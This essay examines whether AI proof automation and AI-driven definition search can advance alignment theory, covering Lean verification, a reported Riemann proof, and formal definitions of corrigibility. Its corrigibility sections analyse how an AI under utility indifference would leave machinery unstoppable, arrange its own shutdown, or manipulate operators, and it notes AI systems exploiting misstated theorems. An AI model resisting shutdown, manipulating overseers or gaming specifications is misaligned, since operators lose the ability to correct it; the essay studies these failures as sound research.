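# Letting AI Choose the Definitions Used in Alignment Theory

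## What proof automation does and does not settle

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves and adjust the training. Alignment theory is the smaller, mathematical part. Theorists want to prove statements such as "a system of this design will always let its operators shut it down" as conclusively as a theorem about prime numbers. Proving such statements long seemed to be a large part of the difficulty. In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in one case for more than a century, so more of the difficulty now lies in choosing what to prove.

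Every term in a proof needs a *formal definition*, a statement in mathematics or code that determines exactly which things a concept covers. For example, an even number is a whole number that equals twice some whole number. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of "honest AI system". A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program or system must do, and a programmer who has one can try to prove that the program meets it.

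### A correct proof about a useless program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification: whatever the input, no number in the output comes before a smaller one. That sounds like sorting. Here is a program with a complete proof that it meets the specification, in a formal language named Lean:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
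    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The remaining lines state and prove that the output is in order, which is true because an empty list has no pair of numbers to be in the wrong order. The proof is valid, but the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

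The repair takes some care too. Requiring every number in the input to appear in the output, and vice versa, still allows a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require each number to appear equally often in both lists.

The *intended concept* is what people mean by "sort" before anyone has formalized it. An *adequate definition* matches the intended concept in every case where someone will use it. A *counterexample* is a case where the two disagree, such as when a definition of "sort" accepts an empty list as the result of sorting a full one. Finding this counterexample takes seconds because everybody knows what a sorted list looks like.

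Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean has two layers. A large, extensible layer translates what a person or machine wrote into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of the result. The kernel can do this without any information about the proof's subject, much as an auditor can check whether the books balance without knowing the trade.

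People wrote nearly all Lean code by hand before *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary-language statements into a formal language. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Carina Hong, the company's chief executive, told Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the definitions in such a library must not "fight with each other". This requires the definitions to be consistent, which is weaker than requiring them to be adequate, since the faulty sorting specification is also consistent.

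### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", he wrote in a post that Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm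 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One day later, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints in full in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), rests on four criteria. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted them as questions eight days before the proof came out. He asked whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

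Software can answer the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The communities used comparison tools to settle whether it proved the right theorem. These tools take a trusted file that holds only the statement to be proved and a second file that holds the solver's proof. They check that the theorem is identical in both, including every definition the statement depends on. If a solver had redefined the zeta function to make the theorem easy, the proof would fail this check.

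The worry about kernel bugs is justified. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean displaying its check marks beside a bogus proof short enough for a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. The defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in all the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the same point. The Riemann proof passed all of the checkers. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

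Only Buzzard's question about the statement needs someone who understands the mathematics, and in this case there is little to read. The statement was already in Mathlib, it fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it, as Xataka notes. In words, it is that whenever the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of *s* is one half. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, while a function in Lean must return something everywhere. A reader also has to understand the underlying definitions, especially that of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that added all this to the library, and specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted the result. People with no stake in this proof had therefore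 settled the statement and its definitions well before the proof existed.

The proof soon became readable. By November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut it to 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since laid out the core argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. But the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the theorem before any of this. People can now trust a proof before anyone understands it, provided they understand the statement it proves.

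In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and claim only that their software can check the first. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommend the comparison tool for checking them. Even with that tool, the check relies on assumptions. Most are about logic or software, but one is that nobody made an error in writing the trusted statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a proof, points out that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, and that the name doesn't guarantee the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems have already exploited misstated theorems.

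A milder version of this problem followed OpenAI's September 2026 announcement on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and are the subject of another famous prize problem. The Lean proof has no logical errors, but mathematicians were still arguing in October over whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Torres summarizes a separate complaint by Alexander Bastounis and two co-authors that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof OpenAI published with it, so the successful check is no evidence for the written argument. Both disputes are about whether the formal text means what people took it to mean, which no proof checker can resolve.

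### Terms with no agreed statement

Number theorists had agreed for 167 years on what the Riemann hypothesis asserts, so an expert could check its translation into Lean against the accepted statement. Alignment theory mostly lacks accepted statements that a formalization could be checked against.

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A first attempt at a formal definition might be that the system never interferes with its off switch. A system that talks its operators out of ever using the switch satisfies this definition, and so does one that first builds a copy of itself with no switch. Both are loopholes, like the empty list in the sorting example. A programmer can confidently close that loophole by adding "and the same items", but nobody can write the missing clause for corrigibility with the same confidence.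 "Agency" and "honesty" are also hard to define. Researchers can argue either way about whether a thermostat is an agent or whether a true but misleading answer is honest, but a formal definition has to include or exclude each case.

The 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* discusses what mathematicians should do now that AI can prove theorems. One commenter gives counterlogicals as an example of a concept that needs philosophical work before there is anything to prove. A counterlogical asks what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A program that reasons about its own choices seems to need counterlogicals, because its code already determines what it will do, which makes every other option logically impossible. Nothing in ordinary mathematics behaves like a counterlogical, so someone must first decide what properties it should have. The commenter adds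 that the formal version must be tractable without losing all its relevance to AI, since a theorist can always simplify a problem by dropping whatever made it matter.

### Whether definitions are the bottleneck

The hope that machine provers could speed up alignment theory predates the Riemann proof and gained ground in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The field with most to gain was *agent foundations*, the branch of alignment theory that studies how to define goals, decisions and beliefs mathematically. Even enthusiasts granted that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalization, and that a prover does not carry out that search. But they argued that the search cannot proceed without proofs. A researcher proposes a definition, tries to prove what ought to follow from it, fails or proves something absurd,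 and then changes the definition. If each round of proving takes months, a researcher can test few definitions in a career.

By the spring of 2026 advocates were using this to argue for large investment. They said AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so for a time people's ability to verify AI systems should grow faster than the systems' capabilities. They also expected theory to help safety more than capabilities, because developers have made AI more capable largely by trial and error, whereas some safety measures have to work the first time. And if alignment turns out to be hard, they reasoned, guarantees are worth more, so making them easier to obtain matters most in the most dangerous situations. They thought people still lacked the means to turn money and computing power into useful theorems, starting with tools for producing good specifications.

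The premise about mathematical ability was a forecast in the spring and has since come true. The premise about a window of time is much less certain, because it depends on two rates of progress that nobody controls. The objection relevant to definitions applies even if both premises are true. Critics argue that the hard part, and most of the work, is turning a messy scientific or philosophical question into a well-defined mathematical one, and that nobody has a general method for this. Very few exact mathematical problems have solutions that would excite an economist or a physicist, and critics could name essentially none whose solution would do much for the safety of advanced AI.

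The critics were discussing problems that start outside mathematics, and for those their point is strong. It would be false for pure mathematics, where the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement from the start but was not proved until last month. Better provers strengthen the critics' point, because the less time it takes to solve a well-posed problem, the larger the share of the total effort that goes into posing it.

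Another worry is that skill at proving may not bring skill at inventing concepts. An AI system could settle nearly any well-specified question and still be poor at finding the concepts that make a subject clear. This weakness would be hard to detect, because the main sign would be problems that the AI failed to solve and people later solved with a new idea, and such cases take years to collect. Alpöge's account of his proof is mixed evidence. In the announcement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and that Claude then got ahead of him, supplying constructions that astonished him. Claude invented these constructions, but for a goal that was already fixed, and Lean could confirm that they worked. In a remark quoted in the same post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing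 writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test". So far, no one can definitely test whether a formula captures what people mean by honesty.

The advocates replied that some problems are closer to a formal statement than others. Ordinary software is close, since programmers broadly know how to write specifications and the sorting example is a beginner's mistake. Properties of minds are far from one, as is the question of whether different starting points for moral reflection would lead to the same conclusions. Problems such as breaking a neural network down into circuits, small groups of components that each carry out an identifiable computation, fall in between, because researchers already have partly mathematical notions to work with. Proof automation can help with these intermediate problems even while the formal version is incomplete,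 because it lets a theorist quickly see what a proposed definition implies.

This is a large concession, because it means that proof automation alone is not enough to make progress on the whole subject. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what matters for safety lies in the middle region. Faster proofs will bring better definitions of corrigibility and honesty within reach if those concepts belong there. If they belong with the properties of minds instead, alignment theorists could soon have an almost unlimited supply of proofs, few of them of results worth proving.

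An obvious response to a shortage of definitions is to have AI write those too. AI systems already draft the questions. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes a new public collection of open AI safety problems for mathematicians, for which Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of material in eight research agendas.

Lean's *Comparator* documents a small version of what can go wrong. It allows a challenge to contain a "definition hole", a blank that the solver fills in. Suppose a challenger who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true leaves a blank for a proposition and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The challenger expects the solver to fill the blank with "true" or "false". A solver can instead fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, and every automatic check will pass. The documentation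 therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills a definition hole.

A request for a definition of corrigibility is a definition hole with far less context to determine the answer. The proposal is to fill it by *definition search*. AI systems would generate many candidate definitions of a term such as corrigibility or honesty and test whether each is adequate. These tests, called *adequacy checks*, could include worked examples, theorems that ought to follow from the definition, and expert review. The systems would keep the candidates that do best, then prove theorems about AI systems using those definitions.

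## What makes a formal definition the right one

A search through candidate definitions needs an account of what success would be. Let *D* be a proposed formal definition and *C* the intended concept, and let the domain of use be every case to which anyone will apply the definition. Then *D* is adequate when

> for every case *x* in the domain of use, *D* applies to *x* if and only if *C* applies to *x*.

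The "if and only if" rules out definitions that are too broad or too narrow. If a definition of corrigibility includes a system that manipulates its operators, a proof that some design satisfies it is falsely reassuring. A theorist may conclude that corrigibility is impossible if the definition excludes every system that ever disagrees with its operators. Adequacy also depends on the domain. The faulty sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order, is adequate for a machine that can only swap neighbouring items, because such a machine cannot lose any, but it fails once the domain includes programs that delete items.

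No proof assistant can verify that *D* is equivalent to *C*, because *C* is informal. A theorist might write a second formal definition, *C′*, that expresses the concept more directly, and prove that *D* and *C′* agree in every case. That proof would be useful, but someone would still have to judge whether *C′* matches *C*. Refuting a definition is easier because one counterexample is enough, provided people agree on how the concept applies to that case.

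Logicians have two purely formal requirements for definitions, which Belnap lists as the standard criteria in *On Rigorous Definitions*. A definition is *eliminable* if we can rewrite any sentence containing the new term as one without it. It is *conservative* if adding it doesn't let us prove anything new in the old vocabulary. Defining a number as the largest prime breaks the second rule, because a contradiction follows. These rules only catch badly formed definitions, so a definition of an honest AI system as one with an even number of parameters would pass both.

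### Truth, fish and computation

The logician Alfred Tarski faced the same gap in the 1930s with the word "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that he wanted a definition that was formally correct and also "materially adequate", meaning that it picks out exactly the things people would intuitively count as true. He found a test for material adequacy. Whatever truth is, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Every sentence yields an equivalence of this kind, and Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, calls a definition of truth adequate if all of these equivalences follow from it. The full test, Convention T, also requires that only sentences count as true, a condition Corcoran and Weber examine in *Tarski's Convention T*. Two definitions that meet both conditions must agree about everything, because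 both tie each sentence's truth to the same fact and neither applies to anything else.

Tarski's check on definitions of truth is about as good as adequacy checks get. One pattern generates an infinite list of test cases, and a logician can prove that a definition passes them all. The only informal step left is judging that the pattern expresses what people mean by truth. But the method relies on the fact that each sentence states the condition under which it is true, whereas a description of an AI system's behaviour doesn't state the condition under which that behaviour is corrigible. Tarski also had to give up part of the ordinary concept of truth. The pattern produces a contradiction when applied to "This sentence is not true", so he defined truth only for languages without their own truth predicate.

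The philosopher Rudolf Carnap regarded such losses as normal. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he called the replacement of an inexact concept by an exact one *explication* and gave four criteria for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also have exact rules of use, be fruitful, meaning that it supports many general laws, and be as simple as the other three criteria allow. One of his examples is the word "fish", which used to cover whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower category because more general laws hold for it. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not, strictly speaking, right or wrong.

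A standard that lets zoologists drop whales from the definition of fish is sensible for zoology but too lenient for a safety guarantee. Everyone could see that the zoologists had dropped whales. If a theorist drops an awkward kind of manipulation from the definition of corrigibility because the remaining concept has better theorems, people will still read those theorems as being about corrigibility, and the dropped cases may be the dangerous ones.

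Mathematicians have been very successful at formally defining computation. In the 1930s they wanted to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on rewriting symbolic expressions. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations, and Alan Turing used an idealized machine with a paper tape. Within a few years mathematicians had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions. The claim that these are the functions people had in mind is called the *Church–Turing thesis*. It remains a thesis rather than a theorem because the idea people had in mind is informal.

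The agreement between these definitions is evidence because people who start from different places are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement between three candidates from one AI model would be much weaker evidence. Even so, agreement alone didn't persuade everyone. Gödel doubted Church's proposal until he saw Turing's argument, which starts from a human clerk who can look at only a limited number of symbols at once and has a limited number of possible states of mind.

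In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair takes this history as a model for alignment theory. Once Turing's definition had captured computation, theorists could make progress on important questions without checking it against reality again. A commenter replies that computation may be an exception, since people have failed to formalize many other concepts that are just as intuitive. Another commenter lists more successes, including instantaneous velocity and information theory. Such lists show that formalization sometimes works brilliantly, but they are little evidence of how likely it is to work for corrigibility, because nobody keeps a comparable list of failures.

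### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Some alignment theorists want a definition to match its concept even outside ordinary cases. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) asks for a definition that still matches the concept when something optimizes hard against it, and calls this the concept's "true name". His example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designer wants the leak to reveal nothing about the signals inside, so he makes the correlation between the two zero. A clever adversary can still extract information using more complicated statistics. If the designer had made the *mutual information* zero instead, no statistical method could have extracted any.

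A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the secret *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average of *X*³ minus the average of *X* times the average of *X*², which is 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0. The correlation is therefore zero. But an eavesdropper who sees *Y* = 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who sees *Y* = 1 knows that it isn't 0. The formula for mutual information is

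```
I(X;Y) = sum over all x, y of  p(x,y) · log2[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]
```

and here it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in the secret. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are statistically independent. In that case seeing *Y* leaves the odds on every value of *X* exactly as they were, and no further calculation with *Y* can change them.

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, which covers many leaks, but an adversary will search for the ones it misses. A true name is in effect an adequate definition whose domain of use includes everything a capable optimizer could bring about. Even mutual information is a true name only for the right concept. If the designer wanted the device to leak nothing at all, a proof about the radio signal would not rule out leaks through its power consumption.

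A true name need not be perfectly precise. Suppose a measure *v* never differs from the true value *u* by more than a small amount ε. Picking the option with the highest *v* then loses at most 2ε of true value, because *v* can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. So a definition that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, but one that is exactly right in almost every case and badly wrong in a few is much more dangerous, because an optimizer may select those few.

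Wentworth proposes an "acid test" for recognizing a true name, which is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Convention T is a test of this kind with a complete list of expected properties, but for most concepts nobody knows whether the list is complete.

### Corrigibility in numbers

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made the best-known attempt to carry out such a test in alignment theory. They start from an informal description. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' control even as it builds new systems. They then study a toy version in which the AI acts once, the programmers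 either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI maximizes the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. The authors list five desiderata for this function:

1. It gives the AI an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It gives no incentive for the AI to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
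4. It gives an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the AI pursues its normal goal.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down is worth 1. An AI that expects the programmers to press the button gains 9 by blocking it, and would pay any price below 9 to do so. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 12, the AI gains 2 by getting itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving until someone reacts. The natural remedy is to make the two outcomes equally good. This is *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, who is one of the paper's authors. Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal, U_S one that rewards shutting down, and *a* the AI's first action. Then

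```
U = U_N           if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)    if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]
```

where E stands for the expected value. In the example *f* is 10 − 1 = 9, so shutting down yields 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will not sacrifice any of its normal goal, however little, just to change the probability of a press.

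The formula meets the first desideratum because the correction depends only on the first action. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction adds the same amount to every option, so the AI picks whatever U_S ranks highest, which is shutting down. The formula also meets the fifth desideratum on a loose reading, because until the button is pressed, the AI behaves exactly like one that pursues its normal goal and believes nobody will ever press it.

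That implicit belief causes the failures. Suppose the AI is writing software to control construction machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands lowers the AI's utility by 0.01. If the AI does this, carrying on is worth 9.99, and *f* makes shutdown worth 9.99 as well. If it doesn't, carrying on is worth 10, while a shutdown would leave heavy machinery running out of control, which might have a U_S of −1,000. But the correction then becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the AI expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 even if someone presses the button. It therefore skips the work to gain 0.01, and nobody can stop the machinery. The result is the same however small the gain and however great the harm, because *f* offsets the harm in the AI's utility. This violates the fourth desideratum and the informal wish that the AI keep the button working, since a repair would lower the AI's utility and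 *f* cancels the benefit.

The theorem about accepting a loss to change the probability of a press does not guarantee the second and third desiderata. Suppose the AI will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula counts only the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads, so this plan is worth 10. The AI will therefore arrange its own shutdown whenever it would otherwise do badly, which violates the third desideratum. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the AI would remove it, which violates the second.

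The theorem is correct, but it only rules out manipulation that lowers the AI's expected score in the cases where nobody presses the button, and building the arm raises that score. The paper proves the theorem for one formal notion of manipulation, then gives a counterexample to that notion involving a coin. It also leaves "shut down" undefined. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, shutting down could mean halting the machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keeping part of itself running for days to make the site safe.

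### Rival definitions since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design intended to satisfy all five desiderata. It replaces the single utility function with five scores, weighted so that safety takes priority over the task. In order of priority, the scores reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every desideratum except the one about successors, which cannot be tested in a single round. A multi-round version covers successors and bounds the probability of a violation when the system has learned the scores imperfectly.

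The truthfulness score is +1 if every message the assistant sends is true, and −1 otherwise. An assistant that sends no messages gets +1 because it has sent nothing false. An assistant that selects true statements to create a false impression also gets +1. Nayebi treats the remaining risk as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating each score accurately, but a system that learned this score perfectly would still have learned the wrong concept of honesty.

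*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility for goals in general, without referring to a shutdown button. A goal is corrigible if the same actions would always be best even if the goal were guaranteed to survive updates sent through official channels. To construct such goals, Hudson lets the AI refuse updates without penalty, scores each action as if the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose walking straight to a target while refusing shutdown is worth 10, and taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Under the new scoring, the best choice is to walk straight there and accept shutdown, which is worth 10 plus the bonus. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal with no loss of performance, although the method must be extended to pass the property on to successors. The method does not discourage actions that prevent updates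 without hindering the goal. For example, an AI that talks to its operators all day can influence whether they send an update by its choice of words, and one wording may serve the goal as well as another.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his proposed remedy, an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter futures. Hudson objects that such an agent isn't reliably corrigible, because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

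Theorists also disagree about what they are trying to formalize. Thornley, like Soares and colleagues, requires that the AI not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this condition because it may be desirable for an AI to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An AI that discovers a dangerous flaw in itself and asks its operators to turn it off would violate the condition, yet many people would call it a good example of corrigibility.

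In the 1930s, the rival definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent, which was a strong reason to trust them. Definitions of corrigibility have not converged in this way, so either most of them are inadequate or theorists are using one word for several concepts.

### Why examples do not settle the matter

Collecting people's verdicts on many cases would not settle which candidate definition is right, partly because many definitions would fit the same verdicts. Even in a domain of only 1,020 cases, a thousand verdicts leave 20 cases open, and 2²⁰ definitions (more than a million) agree with every verdict. Real domains have no limit on the number of cases, so even more definitions would remain.

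Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations differ on emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke constructed a similar case for arithmetic in 1982. "Quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their sums fit both rules. Kripke argued that no fact about the person's past behaviour or thoughts makes it true that they meant "plus" all along.

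Corrigibility could similarly be defined as "accepts shutdown" or as "accepts shutdown during tests". Any system that has only been through tests will have the same record under both definitions.

General laws are better than examples at identifying the right definition. Adding zero should leave any number unchanged, but 60 quus 0 is 5, so this law rules out quus. Two laws, *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1, are enough to determine addition for all whole numbers. Kripke's sceptic would ask what "any number" means, but few working theorists need to answer that. This is a good reason to test a definition by the theorems that should follow from it, as well as by worked examples. However, someone has to know the laws first. The closest thing corrigibility has to laws is the five desiderata, but theorists dispute the third, and utility indifference can appear to satisfy two that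 it violates.

### The reply from natural concepts

In the 1980s, David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that things which share them really resemble each other. On his account, a word refers to the most natural property that fits people's use of it reasonably well, so "green" means green rather than grue. On this view, the count of a million surviving definitions is misleading, because nearly all of them are as contrived as grue. A competent searcher would ignore them and find the concept that people had in mind.

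AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses an empirical version of this idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information needed to predict how a container of gas affects things far away, so the position of each molecule can be ignored. If much of the world is like this, very different learners, human or artificial, should end up with the same concepts. In *Why Agent Foundations?* Wentworth adds that true names should in one sense be the easiest things to find, because they recur in many instances of a concept.

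This reply answers the grue problem, but it leaves two difficulties. The first is that the natural concept nearest to people's usage may not be the one they intended. Zoologists who looked for a natural category near "fish" settled on one that excludes whales. A search that starts from "corrigible" might arrive at "does whatever the current operator says", which is simple and recurs everywhere, but also describes a system that obeys a thief who has stolen the operator's password.

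Some human concepts may not be natural at all. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues this about manipulation. Any full definition of corrigibility has to exclude manipulation, so it must distinguish manipulating people from giving them good advice. According to Byrnes, people make this distinction using an intuition about free will, in which a choice is someone's own if it originates in that person and has no earlier cause. But every desire has earlier causes. The better an AI can predict how people respond to what it tells them, the less this distinction corresponds to anything in its model of them.

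Byrnes then considers more rigorous replacements for the intuition. One proposal would penalize an AI for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. That also discourages telling people true facts, since facts can change what they want. Penalizing large effects of any kind has the same flaw. Another proposal would make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting, but Byrnes thinks that an AI can't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether people understand it, and that what people believe is entangled with what they want. His current guess is that none of these concepts has a true name that would be useful for alignment.

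Wentworth disagrees in the comments. He argues that a general intelligence solves hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that the parts working on these must not overwrite one another's goals, or the system would never accomplish anything complicated. So he thinks any such system needs something like corrigibility among its own parts, and there may be one natural way to achieve it. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it contains no clues about what the definition would be. Byrnes replies that human brains don't have separate parts in this sense. For example, a person concentrating on drying a sweater for an evening out still has the evening in the back of their mind.

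Even if Wentworth is right, getting from his claim to the concept alignment theorists need would take much more work. The parts of a single mind serve a common goal, but corrigibility matters most when the AI's goal differs from the one its operators intended. A rule that keeps cooperating parts from interfering with each other may not work in that case.

### Whether there is a definite concept to match

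A formal definition can be adequate only if the intended concept settles every case. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal verification company Galois, describes how often this condition fails even for ordinary software. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the PDF document format, which has an official standard and many working implementations. The resulting specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what anyone thinks they should do. Every reader repairs faulty files in its own way, so most files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. When Galois engineers ask clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they typically answer that they haven't thought about that situation. Compilers and cryptographic libraries are easier to specify, because their designers and users broadly agree on what they should do and can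 state it in fairly simple mathematics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions distinguishes between clarifying how people use the word "virtue" and describing an ideal that is partly independent of their usage. The same distinction applies to corrigibility. If corrigibility is like temperature, there may be a fact to discover about what counts as corrigible, even in cases nobody has considered. If it is like the PDF format, there is no such fact about those cases, and we can ask only that a definition agree with the concept wherever people's usage is settled.

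Several definitions could pass that weaker test. One might permit an AI to volunteer a fact that it expects will persuade its operators not to shut it down, and another might forbid this. Someone would then have to decide which behaviour is preferable, and they could not settle it by studying more closely what people mean by "corrigible".

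## The argument that delegating the choice requires trusting the AI's judgment

A definition search can generate candidates much faster than people can study them, so something has to decide which ones to keep. The main objection to the proposal is that whatever decides must already know a good deal about what people mean by a word such as "deception", and that in practice this will be the AI. Step by step, the argument runs:

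1. Which definition of a term is right depends on what people mean by it and on what they will use the definition for.
2. A search needs some way to rank its candidates.
3. The ranking can come from people who judge each candidate, from explicit checks, or from the AI's own judgment.
4. People cannot judge every candidate, and explicit checks are incomplete.
5. So the result depends on the AI's judgment of what people mean, even if the AI only filters the candidates and presents a few of them.

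If this is right, the search presupposes part of what the definition was meant to supply.

### Who ranks the candidates

The premise about meaning and use follows from what adequacy is, because people supply both the intended concept and the domain of use. Sophie Bridgers makes a similar point in a forum discussion, where she argues that people are by definition the source of information about human values. Confirming that a system is aligned will therefore take some human input, although this could be expert deliberation with AI assistance rather than snap verdicts. An AI system could in principle rediscover the theory of prime numbers without any information about people, but it would need such information to discover that people call some true statements deceptive.

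Suppose an AI system generates a million candidate definitions of deception, and a panel of experts needs a day to judge each one. Judging them all would take about 4,000 working years. Automatic checks might eliminate 99.9% of the candidates, but the remaining thousand would still take the panel four years. So the panel asks the AI to choose which ones to judge.

If the panel never made mistakes, it could keep rejecting candidates until an adequate one turned up, and the AI's choices would affect only how long that took. But suppose that ten of the thousand candidates are adequate, and that the panel accepts every adequate definition and also, by mistake, 5% of the inadequate ones. It would then accept the ten adequate definitions and about 50 inadequate ones. If the AI presents candidates at random, the first definition the panel accepts has only about a one in six chance of being adequate.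 With the same panel, an AI whose judgment is good enough that half the candidates it presents are adequate would raise that chance to 95%.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a similar shortcut. In its scenario, AI agents have produced more safety research than anyone can weigh, and people ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter. The paper points out that people would then be trusting the agent's judgment about which papers are important instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

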